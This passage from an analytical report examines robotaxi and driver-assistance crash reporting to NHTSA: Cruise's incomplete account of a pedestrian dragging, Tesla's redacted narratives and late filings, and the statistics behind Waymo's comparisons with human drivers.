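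This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. It also argued that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have sent the video to NHTSA the same day. That is a reasonable point about the briefings, but it doesn't explain why the written report was incomplete. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. The admission has limits too, because Cruise made it as part of a bargain to avoid prosecution, and the charge covers an intent to influence an investigation as well as an intent to obstruct one.

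### The injured woman

The woman could seek compensation from Cruise and from the Nissan's driver, if that driver was found. In May 2024, the press reported that Cruise had settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, several times the total of the fines. Cruise did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money was for the dragging.

The dragging was probably important to her claim. The police had cited both her and the Nissan's driver for traffic violations, although they considered the driver most at fault. California courts reduce compensation according to the injured person's share of the blame. Cruise could also argue, as Exponent later found, that its car probably couldn't have avoided hitting her, but it had no such defense for driving on afterward. The best evidence of the dragging was the video, which Cruise held. A lawsuit could have forced the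 company to hand it over, but only if her lawyers knew to ask for it.

The injured pedestrian had no formal role in the main regulatory decisions. The DMV gave Cruise five days to request a hearing on the suspension but offered her nothing equivalent. NHTSA negotiated its settlement with Cruise alone, and the settlement includes a clause saying that it creates no rights for third parties. The civil penalty went to the government, and the U.S. Attorney's Office listed no payment to her among the terms of its agreement. She could complain to these agencies, as any member of the public could, but she could not appeal their decisions.

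### Whether the omission would have come out anyway

There is a good case that the system worked. NHTSA had the full video within a day of the collision, and city officials noticed the dragging the same afternoon. More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging, and many had discussed it in messages that investigators could later read, so the company would have struggled to keep it secret for long. The consequences were severe enough to give other operators a reason to be candid. Prosecutors treated the written report as false even though NHTSA already had the video, so a company cannot rely on separate evidence to make up for an incomplete narrative.

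But nothing in the written reports revealed the omission. An analyst who read only the first report would have learned that a hit-and-run driver had knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi, and would have had little reason to ask what the car did next. NHTSA found out about the dragging because it had asked for video of a crash that was already in the news. Its crash-reporting order does not require companies to submit video, and its analysts spend only minutes on most reports. The DMV learned of the dragging only because another agency mentioned it, and did not have the full video until ten days after its briefing.

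Cruise's other reports suggest that less dramatic omissions can go unnoticed. The company told NHTSA that it had reviewed all its past crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details about the automated system's role. NHTSA credits the discovery to that review. All four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, and Cruise corrected the reports as part of the 2024 settlement.

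## Tesla's crash reports: redactions, late filings and missing mileage

Tesla sends NHTSA a narrative of each crash but claims nearly all of the narratives as confidential, so only the agency can read those. The company reports on two kinds of vehicle. Its customers' cars have Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), which are both Level 2 driver assistance systems despite FSD's name. Its robotaxis, which have carried passengers in Austin since June 2025, use an automated driving system (ADS).

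### One fatal crash in the public file

At about 3 a.m., a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in a freeway lane in Mesa, Arizona, when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the Tesla's driver. Public accounts of the crash did not mention driver assistance. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an ongoing investigation by the electric-car news site Electrek, matched the crash to an entry in NHTSA's files. The table compares that entry with what Waymo's robotaxi entries generally contain.

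| Field | Tesla's entry for the Mesa crash | Waymo's robotaxi entries |
|---|---|---|
| City and state | Mesa, Arizona | Public |
| Vehicle | 2020 Model 3 | Public |
| Automation | Level 2, "verified engaged" | ADS |
| Speed before the crash | 0 mph | Public |
| Worst injury | Death | Public |
| Evidence available | Includes video | Public |
| Narrative | Withheld | Public, often several paragraphs |

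Tesla withheld the narrative, the field most likely to explain why a car with driver assistance engaged was stopped in a freeway lane. A few weeks earlier, a truck had hit another stationary Model 3 on a freeway in Lake Mary, Florida, and killed its driver. State troopers could not explain why that car had stopped either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons in both cases.

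In nearly all its driver-assistance reports, Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for. Without the version, readers often can't tell whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD, or whether two similar crashes involved the same software. According to NHTSA's guide to the data fields, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the redaction mark shows that Tesla has claimed confidentiality, whether or not the agency has ruled on the claim.

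By mid-October 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes to Tesla's entries by comparing the city, time, vehicle and outcome with local news stories. In Clute, Texas, police had suggested that a driver who left the road might have had a medical episode. Tesla's entry listed the car's speed as 104 mph, with driver assistance engaged. In Vineland, New Jersey, a Tesla crossed the median and killed a man in an oncoming SUV. Police said the driver had lost control, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was engaged. Electrek had earlier noticed that this crash was missing from the federal data. It appeared in the next monthly release, so the gap may have been only the normal publication delay.

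Reported Tesla driver-assistance crashes are rising and reached a record 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). On November 18, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further deadly crashes from the federal filings. NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that involved only a tow before the record was set, so looser reporting rules cannot explain it, but more driving with the systems on might.

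None of these entries establishes that the software caused a death. A system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, so the driver may have overridden it by the time of impact. But the relatives of someone killed by a Tesla may not even know that driver assistance was on.

NHTSA's investigators can read and use the parts of Tesla's crash reports that are withheld from the public. Crash reports prompted the investigation described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covered about 2.4 million cars. It examined whether FSD failed to detect that poor visibility had impaired it and failed to warn the driver. In December 2025, the agency asked for further data on 22 reported crashes. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its answer private too.

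### The robotaxi narratives

Until spring 2026, Tesla withheld the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports as well. Torque News counted 697 Waymo incidents with full explanations and 18 Tesla robotaxi reports with none. In May 2026, Tesla refiled its older robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claims. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes each account. The crashes took place between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car.

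Many of the crashes look better for Tesla once the narrative is available. In six of the 17, another road user hit a stationary robotaxi. A city bus scraped one with its bicycle rack, for example, and a pedicab clipped another's mirror. The one person who went to hospital was a safety monitor whose car was moving forward at 2 mph in a turning lane when an SUV hit it from behind.

In five other crashes, the automated system drove into something stationary: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck. In two more, a remote operator was driving after the safety monitor asked for help because the car was stuck or needed directions. The car hit a metal fence at 8 mph in one crash, causing a minor injury, and a construction barricade at 9 mph in the other.

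NHTSA's form has a category for remote operators, but Tesla did not use it for either Austin crash. Before the May refiling, someone who read only the public fields of those two reports would have seen a robotaxi hitting a fixed object and probably blamed the software. Tesla first used the category in a July batch of four reports, described by Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. A robotaxi had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, and a remote operator steered it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. Another of the July reports describes a robotaxi in Dallas hitting a chain across a parking entrance, much as one had in Austin the previous September. Readers can see this similarity only because Tesla now publishes the narratives.

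Tesla has not made the same change for its customers' cars, which account for nearly all its reports. In October 2026, Electrek found that the narrative was still redacted on 99.9% of driver-assistance reports.

### The case for confidentiality

Tesla gives its fullest reasons for seeking confidentiality in a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covering its answers to NHTSA's inquiry into late reports. It argues that the material would show competitors what its software can do, what data its cars transmit, and how its staff find and investigate crashes, saving them the time and money needed to learn this themselves. It also says that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand, that the papers contain vehicle identification numbers that could identify people, and that NHTSA has long treated such material as confidential. Tesla wants the protection to last "in perpetuity".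 Electrek reports that the company has defended the redactions in its crash reports on similar grounds, saying that publication would cause it financial harm.

The argument about competitors is reasonable for a description of Tesla's data systems, but much weaker for a crash narrative. A competitor couldn't copy anything from a sentence saying that a bus hit a stopped car. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but a company can redact those and publish the rest of the narrative. Vehicle identification numbers don't justify withholding a whole document either, since NHTSA already publishes only the first 11 characters of each one in its crash data.

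GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota also sell Level 2 systems but withhold almost none of their crash narratives, according to Electrek. Electrek also accuses Tesla of being selective, because the company released details showing that the driver in a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, had overridden the system.

NHTSA could reject the confidentiality claims. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked in a June 2026 letter why it had not (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A year earlier, when Tesla claimed that all its answers about robotaxi safety were confidential, the agency told Reuters that federal law "restricts" the release of information that companies label confidential (Shepardson, 2025). That explains why NHTSA cannot publish the text while a claim is pending, but not why it leaves claims unresolved. In May 2026, NHTSA said only that it would continue to review whether it could release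 more.

### How a carmaker learns of a crash

A carmaker reporting a crash to NHTSA indicates on the form how it first learned of the crash. The options include a complaint or claim, a message from the police, an employee's report, the media, and telematics (data the car transmits). A connected car can send a signal when its air bags deploy, along with a record of whether driver assistance was on. The carmaker can automatically search this incoming data for reportable crashes.

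If the car sends nothing, the company has to wait to hear of the crash some other way, as Ford did after two fatal BlueCruise crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) says that many companies have "drastically underreported crashes", but does not estimate how many crashes went unreported.

Tesla files about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 so far. Its drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's, as Electrek acknowledges, and its cars are unusually good at reporting their own crashes. The count alone therefore cannot show whether its systems also crash more often per mile.

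Even a car with a good data connection can fail to report a violent crash if the crash destroys its reporting equipment. The senators' letter says this has reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. Tesla may therefore be better than its competitors at counting crashes overall but still miss some of the worst ones.

### The inquiry into late reports

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, a review of whether a company is meeting its legal duties, because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 of these late reports and estimates that the inquiry covers 2.6 million vehicles. Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and others one at a time. It blamed the delays on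 a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Whether a report filed months after a crash is late depends on when Tesla had notice of the crash. If a faulty part in the car never transmitted the data, Tesla may have had no notice until someone told it. If Tesla received the data but its software failed to flag the crash, the company arguably had notice from the time the data arrived.

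NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent in September, asked Tesla when it first had notice of each crash, which outages had affected its databases, and whether communication modules in its cars had malfunctioned. NHTSA also said it had received allegations of crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but Tesla had not reported to the agency, and asked for a list of every such crash since August 2021.

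On October 10, NHTSA replaced this letter with one that dropped the request for the list and asked instead how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data does not support. This request is narrower but important, because a company that waited for its data to confirm an allegation would be breaking the order. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered in September, and whether Tesla had finished searching older data that its systems had failed to screen properly.

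Tesla sent its initial response on November 21, 2025, along with its request for permanent confidentiality. The public can therefore read NHTSA's questions but not the answers Tesla marked as confidential. Electrek reported in October 2026 that the company was still under investigation over its crash reporting.

### Mileage and safety claims

Tesla does publish a running count on its website of the miles customers have driven with FSD, which stood at 6.47 billion when the news article *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading* described it. According to the same page, customers using FSD drive about 5.1 million miles for every major collision and 1.5 million for every minor one. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* explains that Tesla counts a collision as major if an air bag or another irreversible restraint deploys, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on within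 five seconds of the impact.

Outsiders cannot check these rates by dividing the federal crash count by the mileage. The mileage counter covers only FSD, while the federal entries combine FSD and Autopilot, and the software version that might separate them is redacted. The federal order also covers crashes where the system was in use within 30 seconds of impact, instead of five, and includes those in which no air bag deployed but someone went to hospital.

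Tesla's best-known claim is that FSD has about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. In their letter, the senators draw on a Reuters investigation to object that Tesla counted air bag crashes for its own cars but crashes that led to a tow for the national figure. Federal data on air bag crashes was available, and because far more crashes end in a tow than in an air bag deployment, using tow crashes instead makes the average driver look worse.

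The cars being compared also differ in age. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla acknowledges the average car in the US figure is more than 12 years old. Newer cars from many manufacturers have automatic braking and other features that prevent crashes or make them less severe, with or without FSD. Koopman calls the release "marketing puffery".

Road type can distort the comparison even if every crash is counted correctly. If FSD and human drivers both had one crash per million miles on highways and four per million elsewhere, they would be equally safe on each type of road. But if FSD drove 80% of its miles on highways and ordinary drivers drove 30% of theirs there, FSD would have 1.6 crashes per million miles overall and ordinary drivers 3.1, making FSD look almost twice as safe. Tesla partly addresses this by publishing a separate comparison for non-highway driving, where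 it claims a smaller advantage of about five times. Villpress gives figures of 2.9 million miles per major collision for FSD and 505,000 for the average driver, which are probably from that comparison.

A better benchmark would be the same model of car on the same kind of road without FSD. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence page for its European exemption requests, comes closer by comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. It reports 99% fewer minor collisions with FSD during highway lane changes. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes most of the difference in vehicle age, but drivers still choose when to switch FSD on, and they can take over when it makes a mistake. All these figures measure the software and a supervising human together, so they are weak evidence of how FSD would perform alone.

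Robotaxi mileage would be more useful for that purpose, but Tesla's critics have had to estimate it. Fortune (2026) divided about 800,000 miles, extrapolated from a company figure for the previous November, by 14 reported crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis about four times worse. But the federal reports include events as slight as a pedicab clipping a mirror, which the benchmark may well leave out. Fortune's comparison is mismatched, as Tesla's is, but this mismatch probably makes the company look worse.

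## Waymo's crash record and what it shows about safety

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars have driven, so researchers can compare its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance. Outsiders have to estimate that mileage for Tesla's robotaxis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that no other robotaxi company volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS also reports that Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

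Crash counts that aren't adjusted for mileage mostly reflect where the companies drive. Since 2021, the companies have reported 1,352 crashes of automated vehicles in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California State Assembly.

### Counts, miles and chance

Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.8 per million miles, and another has 10 in 2 million, or 5 per million miles.

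Both rates are partly luck. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would have m crashes on average over some distance, the probability that it has exactly k is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of averages that fit the observed count reasonably well. If the true average were at the bottom of the range, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of a count at least as low if the average were at the top. For 40 crashes in 50 million miles, the interval is 28.6 to 54.5 crashes, or 0.57 to 1.09 per million miles. For 10 crashes in 2 million miles, it is 4.8 to 18.4 crashes, or 2.4 to 9.2 per million miles. The two rate intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

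With only two crashes, the second company would have a rate of 1.0 per million miles and an interval from 0.12 to 3.6. That range contains the first company's entire interval, so nobody could say which fleet was safer.

The relative width of a confidence interval depends on the number of events, so rare outcomes take more miles to measure. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo judged 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Measuring deaths, which are much rarer, takes far more miles.

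A confidence interval accounts only for random variation. If a company's data omit half its crashes, or the human drivers in the comparison use more dangerous roads, the interval can be narrow and still be wrong. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about mileage in general. Dividing crashes by miles driven removes one large error, but the comparison also depends on how researchers build the human benchmark and whether it matches the robotaxis' roads and conditions.

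### The miles needed to rule out a human death rate

If a fleet drives N miles without a death, its true death rate could still be above zero. Under a Poisson model, the probability of no deaths when m are expected is e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3. If the true rate were higher than about 3/N deaths per mile, the fleet would have less than a 5% chance of driving N miles without a death. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

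American drivers have had between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a fleet drives N miles without a death, its death rate can be said with 95% confidence to be no higher than about 3/N. A fleet would therefore have to drive 250 million miles without a death to rule out a rate above 1.2 per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, introduced this argument to the debate about automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles.

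By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but the calculation also requires that nobody died. The State Assembly's paper counts two deaths in all the automated-vehicle crashes reported since 2021, without naming the companies. If neither crash involved a driverless Waymo, the upper bound on the company's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the human rate. If one did, the bound would be about 1.7, and if both did, it would be 2.3. With two deaths, Waymo's observed rate would be 0.7, which is below the human rate but could easily be due to chance.

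Waymo says it has not driven far enough to analyze fatal crashes separately, so it counts them together with crashes that cause serious injuries.

A safe fleet could also fail the test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths per 250 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of having none over that distance. A single death, possibly in a crash that another driver caused, would be weak evidence about whether the fleet was more dangerous than human drivers.

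### Waymo's published comparison

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark on a public website, the Safety Impact Data Hub. Its crash data come from the reports it files under the federal crash-reporting order, and it lists the report numbers so that others can check them. For the benchmark, Waymo uses state records of police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table shows what Waymo had reported by June 2026.

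| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying the Poisson method to Waymo's counts and treating the benchmark as exact. The human figures cover billions of miles, so chance variation in the benchmark can reasonably be ignored, but the intervals also leave out any error in how the benchmark was constructed.

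The reductions vary with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes and Waymo had 88, a reduction of 48%. Front-to-rear collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an air bag deployed, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, but this difference is not statistically significant.

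*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) is the latest peer-reviewed version of this work and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of the paper reports reductions, relative to human benchmarks, of 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% in those that injured cyclists and in those that injured motorcyclists, and 96% in injury crashes at intersections. A 2024 paper from the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes overall. Both papers are Waymo's own research.

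Waymo files the crash reports, counts the miles driven, chooses the benchmark and publishes the result. Peer reviewers can test the method, but they do not audit the mileage records.

### Insurance claims and an independent recount

Insurance claims offer a partial check on Waymo's own reports because they come from people seeking money from the company. Waymo compared its liability claims with those of human drivers in a study with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the partnership as unpaid. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

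According to a Waymo announcement quoted by Human Progress, Waymo had nine property damage claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with 78 expected for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, compared with 26. These are reductions of 88% and 92%. Because there were only two injury claims, the Poisson interval for the 92% reduction is wide, from 72% to 99%. Both injury claims were still open, and more could have followed because injured people do not always claim promptly.

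An earlier Swiss Re study covered 3.8 million miles and found no bodily injury claims, which Waymo describes as having "completely eliminated" them. Human drivers would have had about four claims over that distance at the later study's baseline rate. By the rule of three, zero claims is compatible with an average of up to three, so Waymo's true rate could have been as high as three-quarters of the human one. The later, larger study found two claims, which shows why a zero over a short distance should be treated with caution.

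The Swiss Re study also accounts for vehicle age, which distorts Tesla's comparison with the average American car. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's claim rates were still 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for bodily injury, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

The most useful independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the institute's announcement. It uses Waymo's mileage figures and federal crash reports, but the researchers chose which crashes to count. They started with the reports that all robotaxi companies filed between 2021 and 2024. After removing duplicates, they discarded about a quarter of the incidents because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. They then read the narratives of the remaining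 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

The answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of them. Waymo had 89 of these crashes, including 64 over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a Poisson interval of roughly 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

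The results differed more between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and outcomes. Waymo also raises its human benchmark to account for unreported injuries and for the districts where its cars spend the most time. Even if that benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have 80% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

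The IIHS researchers had to rely on narratives that the companies wrote, which can omit important details. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort federal crash narratives from all companies, then compared its answers with the fixed fields in the same reports. The narrative did not mention the injury in at least 7.5% of injury crashes, or the air bag in at least 18% of crashes with an air bag deployment. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the narratives.

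Human readers may be harder to mislead, and IIHS automatically counted any crash in which it knew an air bag had deployed. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes instead of 64. The narratives would have to be far worse than Jang found to account for a gap that large.

### Unreported crashes and mismatched definitions

A robotaxi company must report some crashes that a human driver would not report to the police, so most comparisons of their crash records start out biased against the robotaxi. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

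NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo therefore raises its human benchmark for injury crashes by about 47%. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo concedes that underreporting may differ between cities and that it cannot easily quantify the uncertainty in the national estimate, so the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or air bag deployments. If human crashes in those categories also go unreported, its advantage there is larger than reported.

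Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can also change the result. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's figures count its own vehicles, so the right benchmark is the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate would make human drivers look 44% safer than they are.

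Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. This keeps its crash counts comparable with those from police records, but it leaves out crashes that a Waymo causes without contact, although the federal order covers them.

Towing is a poor measure of severity for robotaxis because companies send a tow truck whenever a car cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the automated vehicle was usually the one hit.

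The definition of a serious injury may favor Waymo. The human benchmark includes every crash in which police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo requests the police report only if its own federal report already lists the injury as serious or fatal, and includes the crash only if police agree. Waymo's count would therefore omit a crash if the company called an injury moderate but police called it incapacitating. IIHS has separately said it is unclear whether companies apply the police definitions of severity. There are so few events that a handful of such cases would affect the result, although three missing crashes would only reduce the improvement from 95% to 90%.

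### Roads, hours, empty cars and software

Waymo limits its benchmark to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It also divides each city into small areas and gives more weight to those where its cars drive most, because downtown streets have more crashes per mile than suburban ones. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day in the same way, since official mileage figures for small areas are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark makes Waymo look less safe than it is if it does an unusually large share of its driving then, and safer than it is if that share is unusually small.

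The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it uses this benchmark because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The benchmark is reasonable for a city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis, but it does not show that the cars drive better than a careful person.

Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty. In California, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but only 32.3 million with passengers. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which reduces injuries without any improvement in driving. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When only occupied robotaxis were included, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42%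 of the difference between the two rates.

Waymo responds that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that air bag crashes are down by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is convincing because empty cars would not reduce the number of air bag crashes.

Waymo is less convincing about the extra traffic from empty cars. It argues that total driving would have to increase by more than 80% before its service caused more crashes, but whether crashes increase depends on how much human driving the service replaces. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a Waymo could drive about five and a half miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. A Waymo mile that replaces no human driving adds some risk.

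Fault is harder to assess from crash rates. Waymo declines to assign it, calling it a legal question, and points to the insurance results. Yet Waymo (2024) called the Swiss Re study "robust evidence" that the company was not responsible for most of its collisions. The low number of claims suggests this but doesn't prove it, since people with minor damage may not file one.

Jang's analysis provides more direct evidence. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, that ratio is one to one. IIHS found that, per mile, Waymo's cars hit others from behind 91% less often than human drivers' cars did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Critics could still explain Jang's ratio by saying that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause others to run into them, but if Waymo's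 cars do this, it has not raised their overall rate of being hit from behind above the human one.

Waymo says its results already include crashes caused by its cars stopping unexpectedly. The results do not include cases where a car blocks a fire engine without a collision.

Finally, the results combine many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by arguing that dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each, and that most of the miles are recent anyway. The second point is increasingly true. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025. More than a third of all its driverless miles therefore date from the first half of 2026.

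In March 2026, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, based on driving up to the previous December. In June, it reported 95% fewer. Both percentages imply about three such crashes in total, which suggests Waymo had roughly none in the 100 million miles added between the two figures, where human drivers would have had about 21. Waymo's newer software may have had none. But Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the newest serious crashes are the most likely to be missing from the count.

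A pooled average can hide a bad update for some time. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 5 million miles, it would add only three or four extra crashes to a running total of 183. Investigators looking for defects would learn more from the individual reports.

### The 2025 break in the data

Since June 2025, robotaxi companies have not had to report some minor collisions. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a year and has 100 collisions, and in 30 of them another driver bumps the robotaxi, causing less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries. The company would report all 100 under the old rules but only 70 under the new ones, so its reported rate would fall from 10 to 7 crashes per million miles even though its driving had not changed.

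A researcher who counted reports instead of crashes would also see a false improvement when companies stopped filing duplicates. After Jang removed outdated versions of reports, crashes with the automation off and parking-lot incidents, the remaining 3,031 reports described only 2,668 separate crashes.

Reporting requirements changed in June 2025, so researchers following a trend past that date need outcomes that companies had to report both before and after it, such as air bag deployments and hospital transports. Waymo (2025) refocused its website on the most severe outcomes that month, which makes its main figures less affected by the change. The IIHS study ends in 2024, so the change does not affect it.

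The order does not require companies to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, although Waymo says it still does. If a van bumps a stationary robotaxi and the passenger has a sore neck but does not go to hospital, the company no longer has to report the crash unless it meets another criterion, such as the $1,000 damage test. The gap is probably small, because robotaxis are expensive to repair and a cautious company might report the crash anyway. But it particularly affects front-to-rear collisions, Waymo's largest source of injury crashes, so a small future fall in that category would be hard to interpret.

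It is also unclear whether the new $1,000 test makes the federal data match police records. IIHS (2026) raised this doubt in its comments to NHTSA and asked the agency to label each report as five-day or monthly. The five-day reports are closer to what the police record, so the labels would let researchers build a more consistent series without reading thousands of narratives.

### What the record supports at each level of severity

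Waymo's record does not support a firm conclusion about whether its cars have fewer scrapes and dents than human drivers, because the comparison mainly measures differences in reporting. NHTSA estimates that at least 60% of human drivers' crashes with only property damage go unreported, while a robotaxi's sensors detect contacts that a person might not notice.

For crashes serious enough that people would normally call the police, Waymo's rate was clearly lower than human drivers' between 2021 and 2024. The estimate that it was 68% lower depends on many judgments about what a reasonable person would report, but no plausible error in those judgments would eliminate the difference.

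The evidence is strongest for injuries and air bag deployments. Both have occurred often enough that chance is a minor concern, and an insurance study and an independent institute reached similar results using different methods. Waymo's injury rate would match that of human drivers only if the company had left more than 800 injury crashes out of its reports. Air bag deployments are the most reliable measure because they take little judgment to identify and do not depend on who was in the car.

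Waymo's cars also have far fewer crashes that cause serious injuries, though the exact reduction is uncertain because the estimate is based on three events and on police reports that may arrive late. The mileage is only now becoming large enough to draw any conclusions about deaths, so it is premature to claim that Waymo has proved it kills fewer people per mile, or that a single fatal crash proves the opposite.

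### Other companies and other cities

Waymo's crash record can't be applied to other companies' cars, which have different sensors, software, maps and rules about when to drive. Any of these could change the crash rate. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the vehicles they studied. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless operations in San Francisco, counting even minor crashes. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million miles over its first million or so, while Cruise had about 59 in its pilot program and 64 in its commercial service. Cruise crashed at least four times as often as Waymo, although both companies drove in the same city with permits from the same regulators.

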